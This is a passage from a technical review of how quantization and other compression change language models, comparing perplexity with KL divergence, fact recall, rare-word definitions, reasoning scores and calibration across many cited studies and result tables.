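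How much this matters depends on how well the original model fits the test text. In *REAL-Q*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities on Wikipedia text for several 4-bit methods, including their own. The table gives their KL figures next to the change in log-perplexity, calculated from their perplexities. Llama-3.1-8B is a base model, trained only to predict text. Qwen3-4B is post-trained, meaning its developers trained it further, for example to follow instructions.

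| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: KL | Llama-3.1-8B: change in log-perplexity | Qwen3-4B: KL | Qwen3-4B: change in log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding | 0.161 | +0.201 | 0.311 | +0.225 |
| GPTQ | 0.050 | +0.054 | 0.135 | −0.006 |
| GPTAQ | 0.040 | +0.044 | 0.112 | +0.066 |
| GuidedQuant | 0.037 | +0.039 | 0.095 | +0.060 |
| REAL-Q | 0.034 | +0.036 | 0.054 | −0.016 |

For the base model, the two columns nearly agree and rank the methods identically. For Qwen3-4B, GPTQ has a larger KL divergence than GPTAQ or GuidedQuant, yet its perplexity is slightly better than the original model's. Its average score on ten benchmarks still fell from 64.9% to 62.3%. Zhang and colleagues explain that post-training isn't designed to minimize perplexity on ordinary text, so a small change in either direction is weak evidence of compression quality.

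llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, the documentation of that program's measuring tool, has similar results for the base model Llama 3 8B. At Q4_K_M, log-perplexity rose by 0.028 and the mean KL divergence was 0.031. At Q2_K, the figures were 0.448 and 0.445.

KL divergence often seems to separate compression methods much more sharply than perplexity does, partly because perplexity includes the unpredictability of the text itself, which is the same for every method and makes the differences look small. *ApexQuant* (2026) reports that several 4-bit methods differed by 8% in perplexity but by a factor of 3.5 in KL divergence. Under Kong and colleagues' formula, divergences of 0.031 and 0.108 would produce both differences. *INT v.s. FP* (2025), a comparison of low-bit number formats, found that the two measures were consistent in most cases.

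Small differences between similar versions are easier to miss. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) describes an experiment in choosing layers for a mixed-precision version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Because of an imprecise calculation, four of the eight layers chosen were wrong, which made the true KL divergence 9.8% higher than with the right layers. Yet perplexity was 0.009 lower with the wrong layers, a tiny difference given that the original model's perplexity was 11.66.

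### Does random error leave perplexity unchanged?

Dutta and colleagues argue that any amount of symmetric noise leaves perplexity unchanged. They compared the log-probabilities that Llama-2-13B and four quantized copies assigned to the actual tokens in Wikipedia text, and found that the differences were spread fairly evenly around zero. If the differences averaged exactly zero, perplexity would stay the same.

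But symmetric errors in the logits don't average out in this way, because the probabilities must add up to one. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its weight in the softmax by 2.72, and subtracting 1 multiplies it by 0.37. These factors average 1.54, so symmetric errors tend to increase the total weight. Dividing by a larger total lowers every probability, including the actual token's.

To see how large the effect is, let ε_j be the error in the logit of token j, and y the actual token. The rise in its negative log-probability is

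$$\ln\Big(\sum_j p_j e^{\varepsilon_j}\Big) - \varepsilon_y \;\approx\; \Big(\sum_j p_j\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_y\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\varepsilon)$$

where the last term is half the variance of the errors, weighted by the original's probabilities. The part in brackets can be positive or negative. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², it averages out over many tokens. The variance term is never negative, and its expected value is

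$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\Big(1-\sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

Random errors therefore raise perplexity, but the increase grows with the square of their size, so small errors raise it very little. The increase is also smallest where the model is nearly certain, because Σp² is then close to 1. Zhang and colleagues use the same property in their method. KL divergence is at its minimum when the two models agree, so it rises slowly at first as their predictions begin to differ.

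Changes in the top token don't shrink nearly as fast. Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.41, 0.40 and 0.19:

| Typical error in a logit (σ) | Expected rise in perplexity | Chance that the top two tokens swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 47% |

Reducing the error from 0.2 to 0.05 cuts the increase in perplexity to a sixteenth but lowers the chance of a swap only from 47% to 36%. Most positions in real text aren't near-ties like this one, so the overall share of changed tokens is much lower.

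Dutta and colleagues tested their argument by adding Gaussian noise to the log-probabilities of the chat version of Llama-2-13B. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5. The share of tokens in the text that the model itself would have picked fell from 61.3% without noise to 58.2%, 42.5% and 21.5%, respectively, and KL divergence rose to 0.20, 1.86 and 5.67.

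These figures are inconsistent. For independent errors with mean zero, the expected rise in log-perplexity equals the expected KL divergence on any text, including text written by people. If both measurements used the same text, perplexity should have risen to about 7, 37 and 1,650. A constant 5.70 seems possible only if perplexity was calculated from noisy log-probabilities whose corresponding probabilities no longer summed to one.

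Another experiment supports the general idea better than this test does. Dutta and colleagues added noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B, which avoids the test's problem because the model still computes its probabilities normally. Accuracy on GSM8K went from 49.4% to 49.0%, while 8.2% of the answers flipped.

Measurements of real quantization suggest that the noise comparison works best for mild compression. The llama.cpp documentation reports how quantizing Llama 3 8B changed the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next in the text. The table's fourth column shows the loss in probability that 1% of tokens exceeded, and the fifth shows the gain that 1% exceeded.

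| Format | Rise in perplexity | Top-token changes | Large losses (percentage points) | Large gains (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 0.04% | 2.3% | −3.7 | +3.5 |
| Q6_K | 0.35% | 4.0% | −6.8 | +6.4 |
| Q4_K_M | 2.8% | 8.1% | −19.6 | +12.1 |
| Q2_K | 56% | 28.9% | −87.2 | +25.9 |

At Q6_K, gains and losses nearly balance, and the top token changes at 1 position in 25 while perplexity rises by about a third of a percent. (The tool stores the original's logits at reduced precision, which accounts for some of the changes at Q8_0.) At Q2_K, the losses are far larger than the gains. According to llama.cpp, balanced changes indicate that quantization is essentially adding noise, while larger losses mean that the model is getting worse. The inference from larger losses is less reliable, because a probability of 0.95 can fall by 95 percentage points but rise by only 5, so large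 symmetric errors in the logits would also produce lopsided changes in probability.

When errors consistently favour certain tokens, the part in brackets no longer averages out. Because it is proportional to the errors and not to their square, it can outweigh the effect of random noise when the errors are small. Perplexity then improves if the errors happen to favour tokens that people use more often than the original model predicts.

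*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of such consistent errors. The researchers measured how 8-bit quantization changed the log-probabilities that models gave to 10,000 texts, and compared the pattern of changes between models. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.98 among Llama 2 models and 0.91 among Llama 3 models.

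However, their estimates of KL divergence are suspiciously large. The median for 8-bit quantization was 0.44 bits per byte of text, more than the 0.40 they found for fine-tuning, and 4-bit quantization was only slightly higher at 0.49. A difference in how they ran the original and quantized models could explain both the size of the changes and some of their similarity.

### A case where perplexity improved

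In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) looked at what happens inside a model when its perplexity stays level or improves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. Duan took existing SAEs for two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and rounded the language models' weights to between 8 and 4 bits while keeping the SAEs fixed.

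Both versions of each model then processed the same text (500,000 tokens for Gemma). For every feature that was active on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model, Duan calculated the correlation between its strength before and after rounding. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5.

Duan measured Gemma's perplexity both in separate blocks of 256 tokens and with a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, which gives the model more preceding text.

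| Gemma-2-2B | Perplexity change, separate blocks | Perplexity change, sliding window | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +2.6% | +0.8% | 99.1% |
| 7 bits | −5.6% | −6.5% | 81.3% |
| 6 bits | +4.0% | −3.5% | 51.3% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved under both methods of measurement, even though nearly one feature in five had degraded. The logits differed from the original model's by an average of 0.58, up from 0.31 at 8 bits. At 6 bits, perplexity appeared to improve under one method and worsen under the other. No features counted as damaged at 6 or 7 bits, so the degraded ones had become less precise but hadn't disappeared.

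The improvement at 7 bits appeared in all five random subsets of the text that Duan tried, so it wasn't a result of sampling. But the original Gemma's perplexity was unusually high, at 458.5 with separate blocks and 46.4 with the sliding window. Zhang and colleagues measured 16.7 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on text from the same Wikipedia collection. The two models have different vocabularies, but a gap this large still suggests that something in Duan's set-up kept Gemma from predicting normally. When a model fits the text this badly, rounding errors are more likely to improve its predictions by accident. Duan suggests that rounding may have acted as mild regularization, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, but didn't establish the cause.

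The share of surviving features also depends on the layer and the survival threshold. In Pythia-70M at 6 bits, 62.4% survived in the layer that Duan mainly studied, but 99.95% did in an earlier layer. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 raised the 62.4% to 80%. Duan didn't test whether the degraded features changed what the models write. The result matters most to researchers who use features to monitor or steer a model, because good perplexity doesn't guarantee that features found in the original work the same way in the compressed version.

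## Which knowledge is lost when perplexity looks acceptable?

Two studies tested whether compression removes facts that a model learned in training. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, pruned and quantized the Vicuna chat models and gave them trivia questions to answer from memory. Pruning 30–35% of the weights lowered scores by more than 5%, although perplexity hardly changed until 45–60% had been removed. Even 8-bit quantization lowered scores by 8–10%. Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Compression*, tested older models such as BERT on sentences with a missing word, for example a person's birthplace. Rounding BERT's weights and activations to 8 bits cut its accuracy on 34,000 such sentences from 30.3% to 11.5%, while rounding only its attention layers left it at 29.9%. Later work confirmed that recall of facts can suffer more than perplexity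 suggests. But it also found that good 4-bit weight quantization usually does little harm in models above a billion parameters, so these early 8-bit losses don't seem typical.

### Recalling a fact and finding it in a text

In closed-book question answering, the model has to answer from its weights alone. In reading comprehension, it has to find the answer in a passage included in the prompt. Jaiswal and colleagues tested both with TriviaQA questions. When the prompt included relevant documents, Vicuna-13B stayed within 5% of its original score with half its weights pruned, or with 4-bit weights. A compressed model may therefore fail to recall a fact but still be able to use it when the prompt includes it.

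Few tokens in ordinary text depend on recalling a rare fact. Grammar and common phrases make many tokens easy to predict, and a name that is hard to predict at first is easier later in the text because the model can copy it. A model can therefore become much worse at recalling rare facts with little increase in perplexity, whereas every question on a closed-book test depends on recalling a fact.

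### Closed-book losses with 4-bit activations

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) give the most detailed comparison of the two in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*. They rounded the activations that enter each linear layer (the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation) to 4 bits and, in their main experiments, left the weights at 16 bits. Before rounding, they applied a Hadamard rotation, which mixes the values so that no single one is far larger than the others, and they undid it afterwards. They also capped the largest values so that the rest could be rounded in finer steps, and chose the cap that gave the lowest perplexity.

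They tested four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 closed-book questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from NQ-Open. For comparison, they also used CoQA, which has questions about a short passage, and six tests from LongBench, which have questions about documents of up to 8,000 tokens. The table shows relative changes from the original models, calculated from their scores.

| Model | Perplexity | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | CoQA | LongBench |
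|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +7% | −10% | −15% | −3% | −8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +16% | −17% | −22% | −4% | −11% |
| Qwen3-4B | +10% | −13% | −23% | −1% | −15% |
| Gemma-2-2B | +6% | −14% | −11% | −1% | – |

Closed-book accuracy fell by 10–23%, while perplexity rose by 6–16%. Performance held up best when the answer came from a short passage, but it sometimes fell even with the answer in the prompt, as on LongBench. The two Qwen3 models also lost 14% and 17% on DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic on the facts in a passage.

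A 10% rise in perplexity and a 10% fall in accuracy are different quantities, so comparing their sizes proves little. A comparison at nearly equal perplexity is more convincing. For Llama-3.2-3B without the cap, Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same average power. Perplexity was 8.84 with the rounding error and 8.94 with the noise. But of the 777 closed-book questions that the original model answered correctly, the model got 227 wrong with the rounding error and 506 wrong with the noise.

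Not every kind of quantization causes losses this large. The bitsandbytes modes that Dutta and colleagues tested flipped only 2–4% of TriviaQA answers, but those modes keep activations at 8 or 16 bits, and most of the models were larger.

### Which facts go first?

Sathyanarayanan and Xu didn't know how often each fact appeared in the training data, so as a rough substitute they counted how many of the other three original models could answer the same question. At the best 4-bit setting, three of the four models lost 43–51% of the correct answers that no other model shared and only 6–9% of those that all the others shared, a six- to eightfold difference. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 43% and 19%, but it had only 18 correct answers that no other model shared.

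Even among correct answers to which the original models gave similar probabilities, the compressed models lost 38–56% of those that no other model got right and 9–12% of those that all the others got right. This comparison matches answers by probability because an answer that only one model gets right might be a lucky guess, which any disturbance could change. In a regression that included both this probability and the number of other models that got the answer right, each additional model cut the odds of losing the answer by about half, and the probability added little.

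This doesn't rule out the margin explanation, because the researchers measured the probability of the right answer, not its lead over the second most likely answer. Random noise also removed mostly the same kind of fact. Rare facts therefore seem to be fragile under many disturbances, and their loss may not be specific to quantization.

### How well does perplexity rank the versions?

Perplexity was much better at ranking versions of the same model than at showing how much each had lost. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared pairs of settings within each model, and in 33 of 34 pairs, the setting with the higher perplexity also lost more closed-book accuracy. Perplexity also correctly ordered 27 of 29 pairs on CoQA and 21 of 23 on LongBench. A specially designed test, which had the model recall values from a list of random tokens, correctly ordered only 27 of the 34 closed-book pairs.

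This makes perplexity useful for tuning. On Llama-3.2-3B, choosing the cap by perplexity cut the loss on TriviaQA from 11.6 to 5.9 percentage points. Perplexity is less useful for deciding whether the remaining loss is acceptable. Also rounding that model's weights to 4 bits raised perplexity only from 8.36 to 8.74, but more than doubled the TriviaQA loss, to 13.3 points.

The ranking is less reliable when many small values are rounded to zero. The 4-bit grid in this study runs from −7 to 7 steps, and the largest value sets the step size. If that value is 14, the step is 2, and every value between −1 and 1 becomes zero. Without a rotation, a few very large values often make the step large enough to erase many smaller ones. In the inputs to one type of layer, 93–98% of the values became zero, and they accounted for 19–31% of the input's energy (the sum of its squared values). After a full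 rotation, only about 20% became zero, and they accounted for 0.5% of the energy.

Ordinary rounding moves some values up and others down, so many of the errors cancel. Deleting small values always moves them toward zero, which removes part of the signal. Sathyanarayanan and Xu showed the difference by rounding the output of one block of layers to 3 bits, without rotation, and testing whether models could continue a repeated sequence. The models typically kept 0.1% of their accuracy. They kept 68% when random noise of the same size replaced the rounding errors, and 70% when the real errors were given random signs. Since the errors were the same size each time, their pattern caused the damage.

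Perplexity can rank two compressed versions of a model in the wrong order. A 6-bit version of Gemma-2-2B without rotation had a perplexity of 11.42, better than the 13.33 of a rotated 4-bit version with too low a cap. But on questions about documents of about 4,000 tokens, the unrotated version scored 30% and the rotated one 51%. Although the test had only 50 questions, chance would not easily explain a gap this large.

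Closed-book answers showed a similar problem in Qwen3-1.7B. An unrotated version with a perplexity of 14.98 lost 23 points on TriviaQA, about as much as a rotated version with a perplexity of 16.80. The other three models had no such gap. One suggested check is the crest factor, an input's largest value divided by its root mean square. It was below 4 after full rotation and averaged between 7 and 47 without it. But the crest factor is only a warning sign, because it didn't predict which models would have the problem.

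### Rare words that a model can use but not define

*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested for a similar kind of loss in GGUF files. It covered 27 chat models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, each in several formats, in most cases down to Q2_K. The test used 429 rare English words, such as "recondite" and "pusillanimous". A typical word on the list occurs about once in 4.6 million words of English.

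Each model had two tasks. In the first, it wrote three sentences containing a given word, and a program checked only that the word appeared. In the second, it defined the word in one sentence, and a program compared the definition with a list of synonyms. An AI judge then graded all 98,409 definitions with the models' names hidden. The losses it measured differed from the program's by an average of only 2.5 percentage points.

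The original Granite-4.0-H-1B, an IBM model, correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Its compressed Q2_K version replied that "dirge" wasn't a recognised English word and might be a misspelling of "dire", but when asked to use the word, it wrote, "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Across the whole word list, the Q2_K version included the requested word almost as often as the original did, but the number of correct definitions fell from 362 to 204, with 179 lost and 21 gained.

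At Q2_K, three of the 27 models almost completely stopped working. Among the working models that had a Q2_K version, the seven below 2 billion parameters lost 20–67% of their definitions, while most larger ones lost less than 15%. Among the 27 Q4_K_M files, none from a model with at least a billion parameters lost a significant number of definitions, although another supplier's version of Llama-3.2-1B lost 5%. Two of the three models below a billion parameters lost 8% and 12.5%.

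Copying a word from the prompt is easier than defining it, so the contrast between the two tasks doesn't by itself show that a word's rarity matters. Singh and colleagues therefore also asked for definitions of 100 common words. Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 12% of these, which could be chance, compared with 44% of the rare ones. Losses were significantly larger for rare words in six of the eight models below 2 billion parameters. Within the rare list, Granite lost 57% of the words it had originally known in the rarest third and 37% in the least rare third.

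They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text for nine sets of files. The table compares each Q2_K version with the original, or with an 8-bit version for Granite-4.0-H-7B.

| Model | Rise in perplexity | Definitions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-7B | 18% | −1% (a small gain) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 4% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 48% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Unsloth's file) | 94% | 44% |
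| LFM2.5-1.2B | 138% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 145% | 67% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Ollama's file) | 158% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | from 9 to 21,797 | 100% |

Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.0-H-1B had nearly the same rise in perplexity, but Granite lost twelve times as large a share of its definitions. Perplexity did clearly show that the Qwen2.5-3B file was useless, and it showed which supplier's version of Llama-3.2-1B was worse. Across all nine files, the rank correlation between the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions was 0.96, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

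Most engineers would reject a compressed version whose perplexity had risen by 45%, so these results are weak evidence that models lose rare words while perplexity looks fine. They are stronger evidence that the same rise in perplexity means different things for different models. The perplexity test also couldn't have measured the loss of these words directly, because a typical word from the list has only about a 1% chance of appearing in the 51,200 tokens of text it used.

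In an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2026), described by Singh and colleagues, however, compression reduced accuracy proportionally more on questions about popular people and things than on questions about obscure ones. The experiment applied eleven compression methods to three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Those models are larger than the ones in which rare words disappeared, and the popularity of a subject isn't the same as the rarity of a word, so it is unclear whether the pattern in small models extends to large ones.

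### Does knowledge suffer more than reasoning?

A broader comparison, *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, EMNLP 2026), seems to point the other way. It covers pruning, quantization and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original. It reports how much of the original's score each compressed model kept, averaged over several tests. The table shows one method of each kind for each of the paper's two main models.

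| Model and method | Knowledge kept (%) | Reasoning kept (%) | Instruction following kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 83.7 | 40.2 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit GPTQ | 99.9 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled (Minitron-Depth) | 92.3 | 47.0 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 90.4 | 79.2 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit GPTQ | 99.1 | 99.1 | 91.1 |
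| Qwen2.5-7B, distilled (Low-Rank Clone) | 91.9 | 57.3 | 91.1 |

Reasoning suffered more than knowledge in 16 of the 17 combinations of model and method, and the two were level in the other. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that developers have tuned compression methods to do well on the usual knowledge benchmarks. In support of this, they found that changing SparseGPT's sample text from ordinary web pages to mathematics and science questions raised the pruned Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from 36.9% to 55%. The same change did not significantly improve the scores of quantized models.

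But all six of their knowledge tests are multiple choice, and some, such as HellaSwag and Winogrande, test common sense more than facts. A model can pick the right answer from a list even when it can't produce that answer unaided. Jaiswal and colleagues also found that pruning lowered scores more gradually on multiple-choice questions than on questions that required an exact answer.

Guessing also makes multiple-choice knowledge look better preserved than it is. Pruning with Wanda lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 61.4% to 40.6%, so the model kept 66% of its score. But guessing among four options would score 25%. The model's lead over guessing fell from 36.4 points to 15.6, so it kept 43% of that lead. On GSM8K, where guessing earns almost nothing, it kept 25% of its score.

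The format of the tests can't explain the whole gap. The distilled Minitron-Depth model scored 60.9% on MMLU, almost the same as the original model, but only 30% on GSM8K, where the original scored 76.8%. Multi-step reasoning can therefore get much worse while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changes. The comparison didn't include a test of closed-book recall, so it's unclear whether that would have held up as well.

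### Why do losses outnumber gains?

On multiple-choice tests, mild compression often corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils. In the closed-book results, losses far outnumber gains. With their best 4-bit settings, the four models that Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested each lost 139–164 correct answers on 2,000 questions and gained 44–58, or roughly three losses for every gain. Harsher settings caused between three and seventeen losses for every gain.

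This imbalance is weaker evidence that quantization removes knowledge than they suggest. They argue that noisier answers would produce more equal gains and losses. With four options, a changed answer does have a fair chance of being right, but when the model has to name a person or a year, it could change to any of thousands of wrong answers. Even random changes would then spoil many more answers than they corrected. The best settings lost at least 18% of each model's right answers but corrected fewer than 5% of its wrong ones.

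When models have to write out their answers, though, losses don't always far outnumber gains. When Dutta and colleagues added noise to a model's weights, its gains and losses on GSM8K nearly balanced. A model that solves about half of these problems probably comes close to solving many of the others, so a small disturbance can help as well as hurt. The disturbance is much less likely to supply a fact the model never learned, such as the name of a river.

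Losses can therefore outnumber gains even under mild compression, if the model must produce a specific fact and has no good alternative answer. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether a lost fact is gone from the weights or still there but too weak to determine the model's answer.

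## Does a compressed model stay as confident and as well calibrated?

Compression can change how sure a model is of an answer even when the answer stays the same. On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence is usually the probability it gives to the option it chooses, with the options' probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. (This has nothing to do with the calibration data that methods such as GPTQ use to choose their rounding.) *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formal condition, for every confidence level p:

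$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=p) = p$$

Here f(X) is the confidence, and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A calibrated model need not be accurate. A model that gets 60% of questions right and has a confidence of 0.6 on every question meets the condition, but its confidence doesn't help tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort n answers into M bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

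$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all with a confidence of 0.9, and 90 are right. Its ECE is 0. After compression, the same 90 answers are right, so accuracy hasn't changed and no answer has flipped. But confidence on all 100 drops to 0.8, which raises ECE to 0.10. A program that accepts only answers with confidence above 0.85 would then reject all 100, though it accepted them all before compression.

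ECE depends on how answers are binned by confidence, as *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) warns. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 0.82 and gets 36 right, then gives 50 with confidence 0.88 and gets 49 right. In a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, accuracy and average confidence are both 0.85, so ECE is 0. Splitting that bin at 0.85 raises ECE to 0.10, because the model is overconfident by 0.10 on the first group and underconfident by 0.10 on the second. Comparing an original model with its compressed version therefore requires the same binning rule for both.

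### An early study of 4-bit models

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, used GPTQ to round the weights of 13 models to 4 bits. They tested BLOOM and OPT in several sizes, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-7B on six sets of common-sense, science and reading questions. On HellaSwag, the four models with about 7 billion parameters gave the right answer a lower probability on average, with drops ranging from 0.6 points (OPT) to 3.1 points (LLaMA). Their confidence in the answer they chose stayed between 96% and 97%.

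The lower confidence in the right answer probably reflects lost accuracy, not growing doubt. These models gave almost all the probability to one answer, so the average probability of the right answer was nearly the same as their accuracy (61.1% and 61.3% for the original Mistral). LLaMA was already badly overconfident before compression, and its calibration error on HellaSwag then rose from 37.8% to 41.9%.

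Proskurina and colleagues grouped the HellaSwag questions by the original model's confidence and found that confidence shifted most where it had been low, which is also where most flips occur. The direction of the shift varied between models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, LLaMA's average confidence fell from 75.8% to 69.0%, while BLOOM-1.1B's rose from 70.6% to 73.3%.

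Some of the calibration errors the paper reports are hard to interpret. The original Mistral got 81% of PIQA questions right with an average confidence of 95%. With the reported confidences, the standard formula can't produce an error above about 20%, yet the paper gives 45%. Its appendix describes sorting answers by the probability of the right option instead of the chosen one, which may explain the difference.

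### Do later measurements agree?

Later studies also found that mild quantization usually changes average confidence very little. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports slightly lower confidence in most 4-bit models and a few larger drops, such as 11% for Llama-2-7B on PIQA.

*Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) measured confidence and accuracy together on 1,200 multiple-choice questions for two small Qwen3 models compressed by simple rounding. The last column of the table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. At 0.5, confidence gives no information about which answers are right.

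| Model | Weights | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 bits | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8 bits | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 bits | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 bits | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 bits | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 bits | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 bits | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

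At 4 bits, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 14 points but its confidence barely changed, so it became much more overconfident. At 3 bits, both models' accuracy was close to chance, but the smaller model had become more confident and the larger one less confident. Good 4-bit methods do less damage than simple rounding, especially in larger models, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

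The smaller model's false confidence at 4 bits seems to come partly from a preference for certain letters, since it often chose the same letter regardless of the option it labeled. When Khan and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities over four orders of the options, with each option appearing once under each letter, ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.09 and accuracy rose to 48%. This method requires four runs per question.

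Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, testing 4-bit versions of eight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Depending on the method, expected calibration error (ECE) was worse than the original model's in 58–67% of the 72 model-benchmark pairs, and accuracy was worse in 76–85%. Confidence rose on some tasks and fell on others, but the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed.

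Removing layers also has mixed effects on calibration. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, deleted up to 16 attention layers from five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. ECE generally rose for Mistral and Llama but fell for the Qwen models on sentiment analysis, perhaps because their confidence and accuracy fell together. ECE sometimes changed a lot while accuracy stayed fairly steady, mostly on tasks with answers only a token or two long.

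For most of these models, whether ECE rises or falls depends on whether confidence or accuracy drops more. If an overconfident model loses 5 points of confidence and 2 of accuracy, its average confidence moves closer to its accuracy, whereas losing 2 points of confidence and 5 of accuracy widens the gap. A lower ECE therefore doesn't always mean the model has improved, because ECE can fall when a model loses some accuracy and much more confidence.

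*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026), the study of popular and obscure facts mentioned earlier, measured confidence in a written answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, then rescaled it to match how often such answers were right. ECE tended to improve under compression, but the largest improvements came from models so damaged that their accuracy and confidence were both near zero.

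Under mild compression, including 4-bit GPTQ, 22–35% of the answers that had been right became wrong. The median confidence in newly wrong answers was about 0.4 to 0.6 under mild to moderate compression. After the rescaling, roughly half of all answers with a confidence of 0.5 should be wrong, so these errors aren't evidence of overconfidence, although Wu and colleagues take them as a sign that compressed models stay confident in their new mistakes. A confidence cut-off of 0.4 would still accept many of the new errors.

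Evidence about reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, is less direct. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that aggressive quantization mainly affected tokens that express hesitation or a change of course, and hardly affected mathematical tokens. The models often reached the right intermediate answer but didn't settle on it. Lowering the scores of 50 hesitation markers shortened the reasoning by 12–23%. This looks like underconfidence, but a model's written reasoning can be hesitant even when it gives its final answer a high probability, so the finding doesn't establish how well calibrated the final answers are.

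The evidence of underconfidence is clearer in the diffusion models mentioned earlier, which keep only tokens whose confidence reaches a threshold. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* found that quantization shrank the gap between the two highest logits to about 74% of its original size, while the overall spread of the logits stayed the same. In one small sample, only 46 of the 69 tokens that had passed the threshold before quantization still passed it afterward. When fewer tokens pass, the model needs more steps to finish a text, even if its top choices are the same.

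### Distributions that move under a stable answer

Confidence describes only the chosen answer. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the whole next-token distribution at the end of each prompt, using five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in five GGUF formats on four benchmarks. It measured both total variation, which is the share of probability that moved, and Jensen–Shannon divergence. The second measure averages the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint of the two, so it stays finite even when one model gives a token almost no probability.

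Q4_0 in the table is an older 4-bit format that, unlike the K formats, treats all layers alike.

| Model and test | Format | Accuracy, original → compressed (%) | Flips (%) | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIQA | Q4_K | 77.3 → 77.1 | 2.7 | 0.052 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIQA | Q4_0 | 77.3 → 77.2 | 4.1 | 0.215 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIQA | Q2_K | 77.3 → 74.6 | 10.7 | 0.257 | 0.050 |
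| Teuken-7B, PIQA | Q4_0 | 68.9 → 68.7 | 4.8 | 0.560 | 0.225 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, BoolQ | Q2_K | 62.2 → 62.2 | 0.0 | 0.280 | 0.058 |
| Mistral-7B, BoolQ | Q4_0 | 65.6 → 62.2 | 26.0 | 0.029 | 0.001 |

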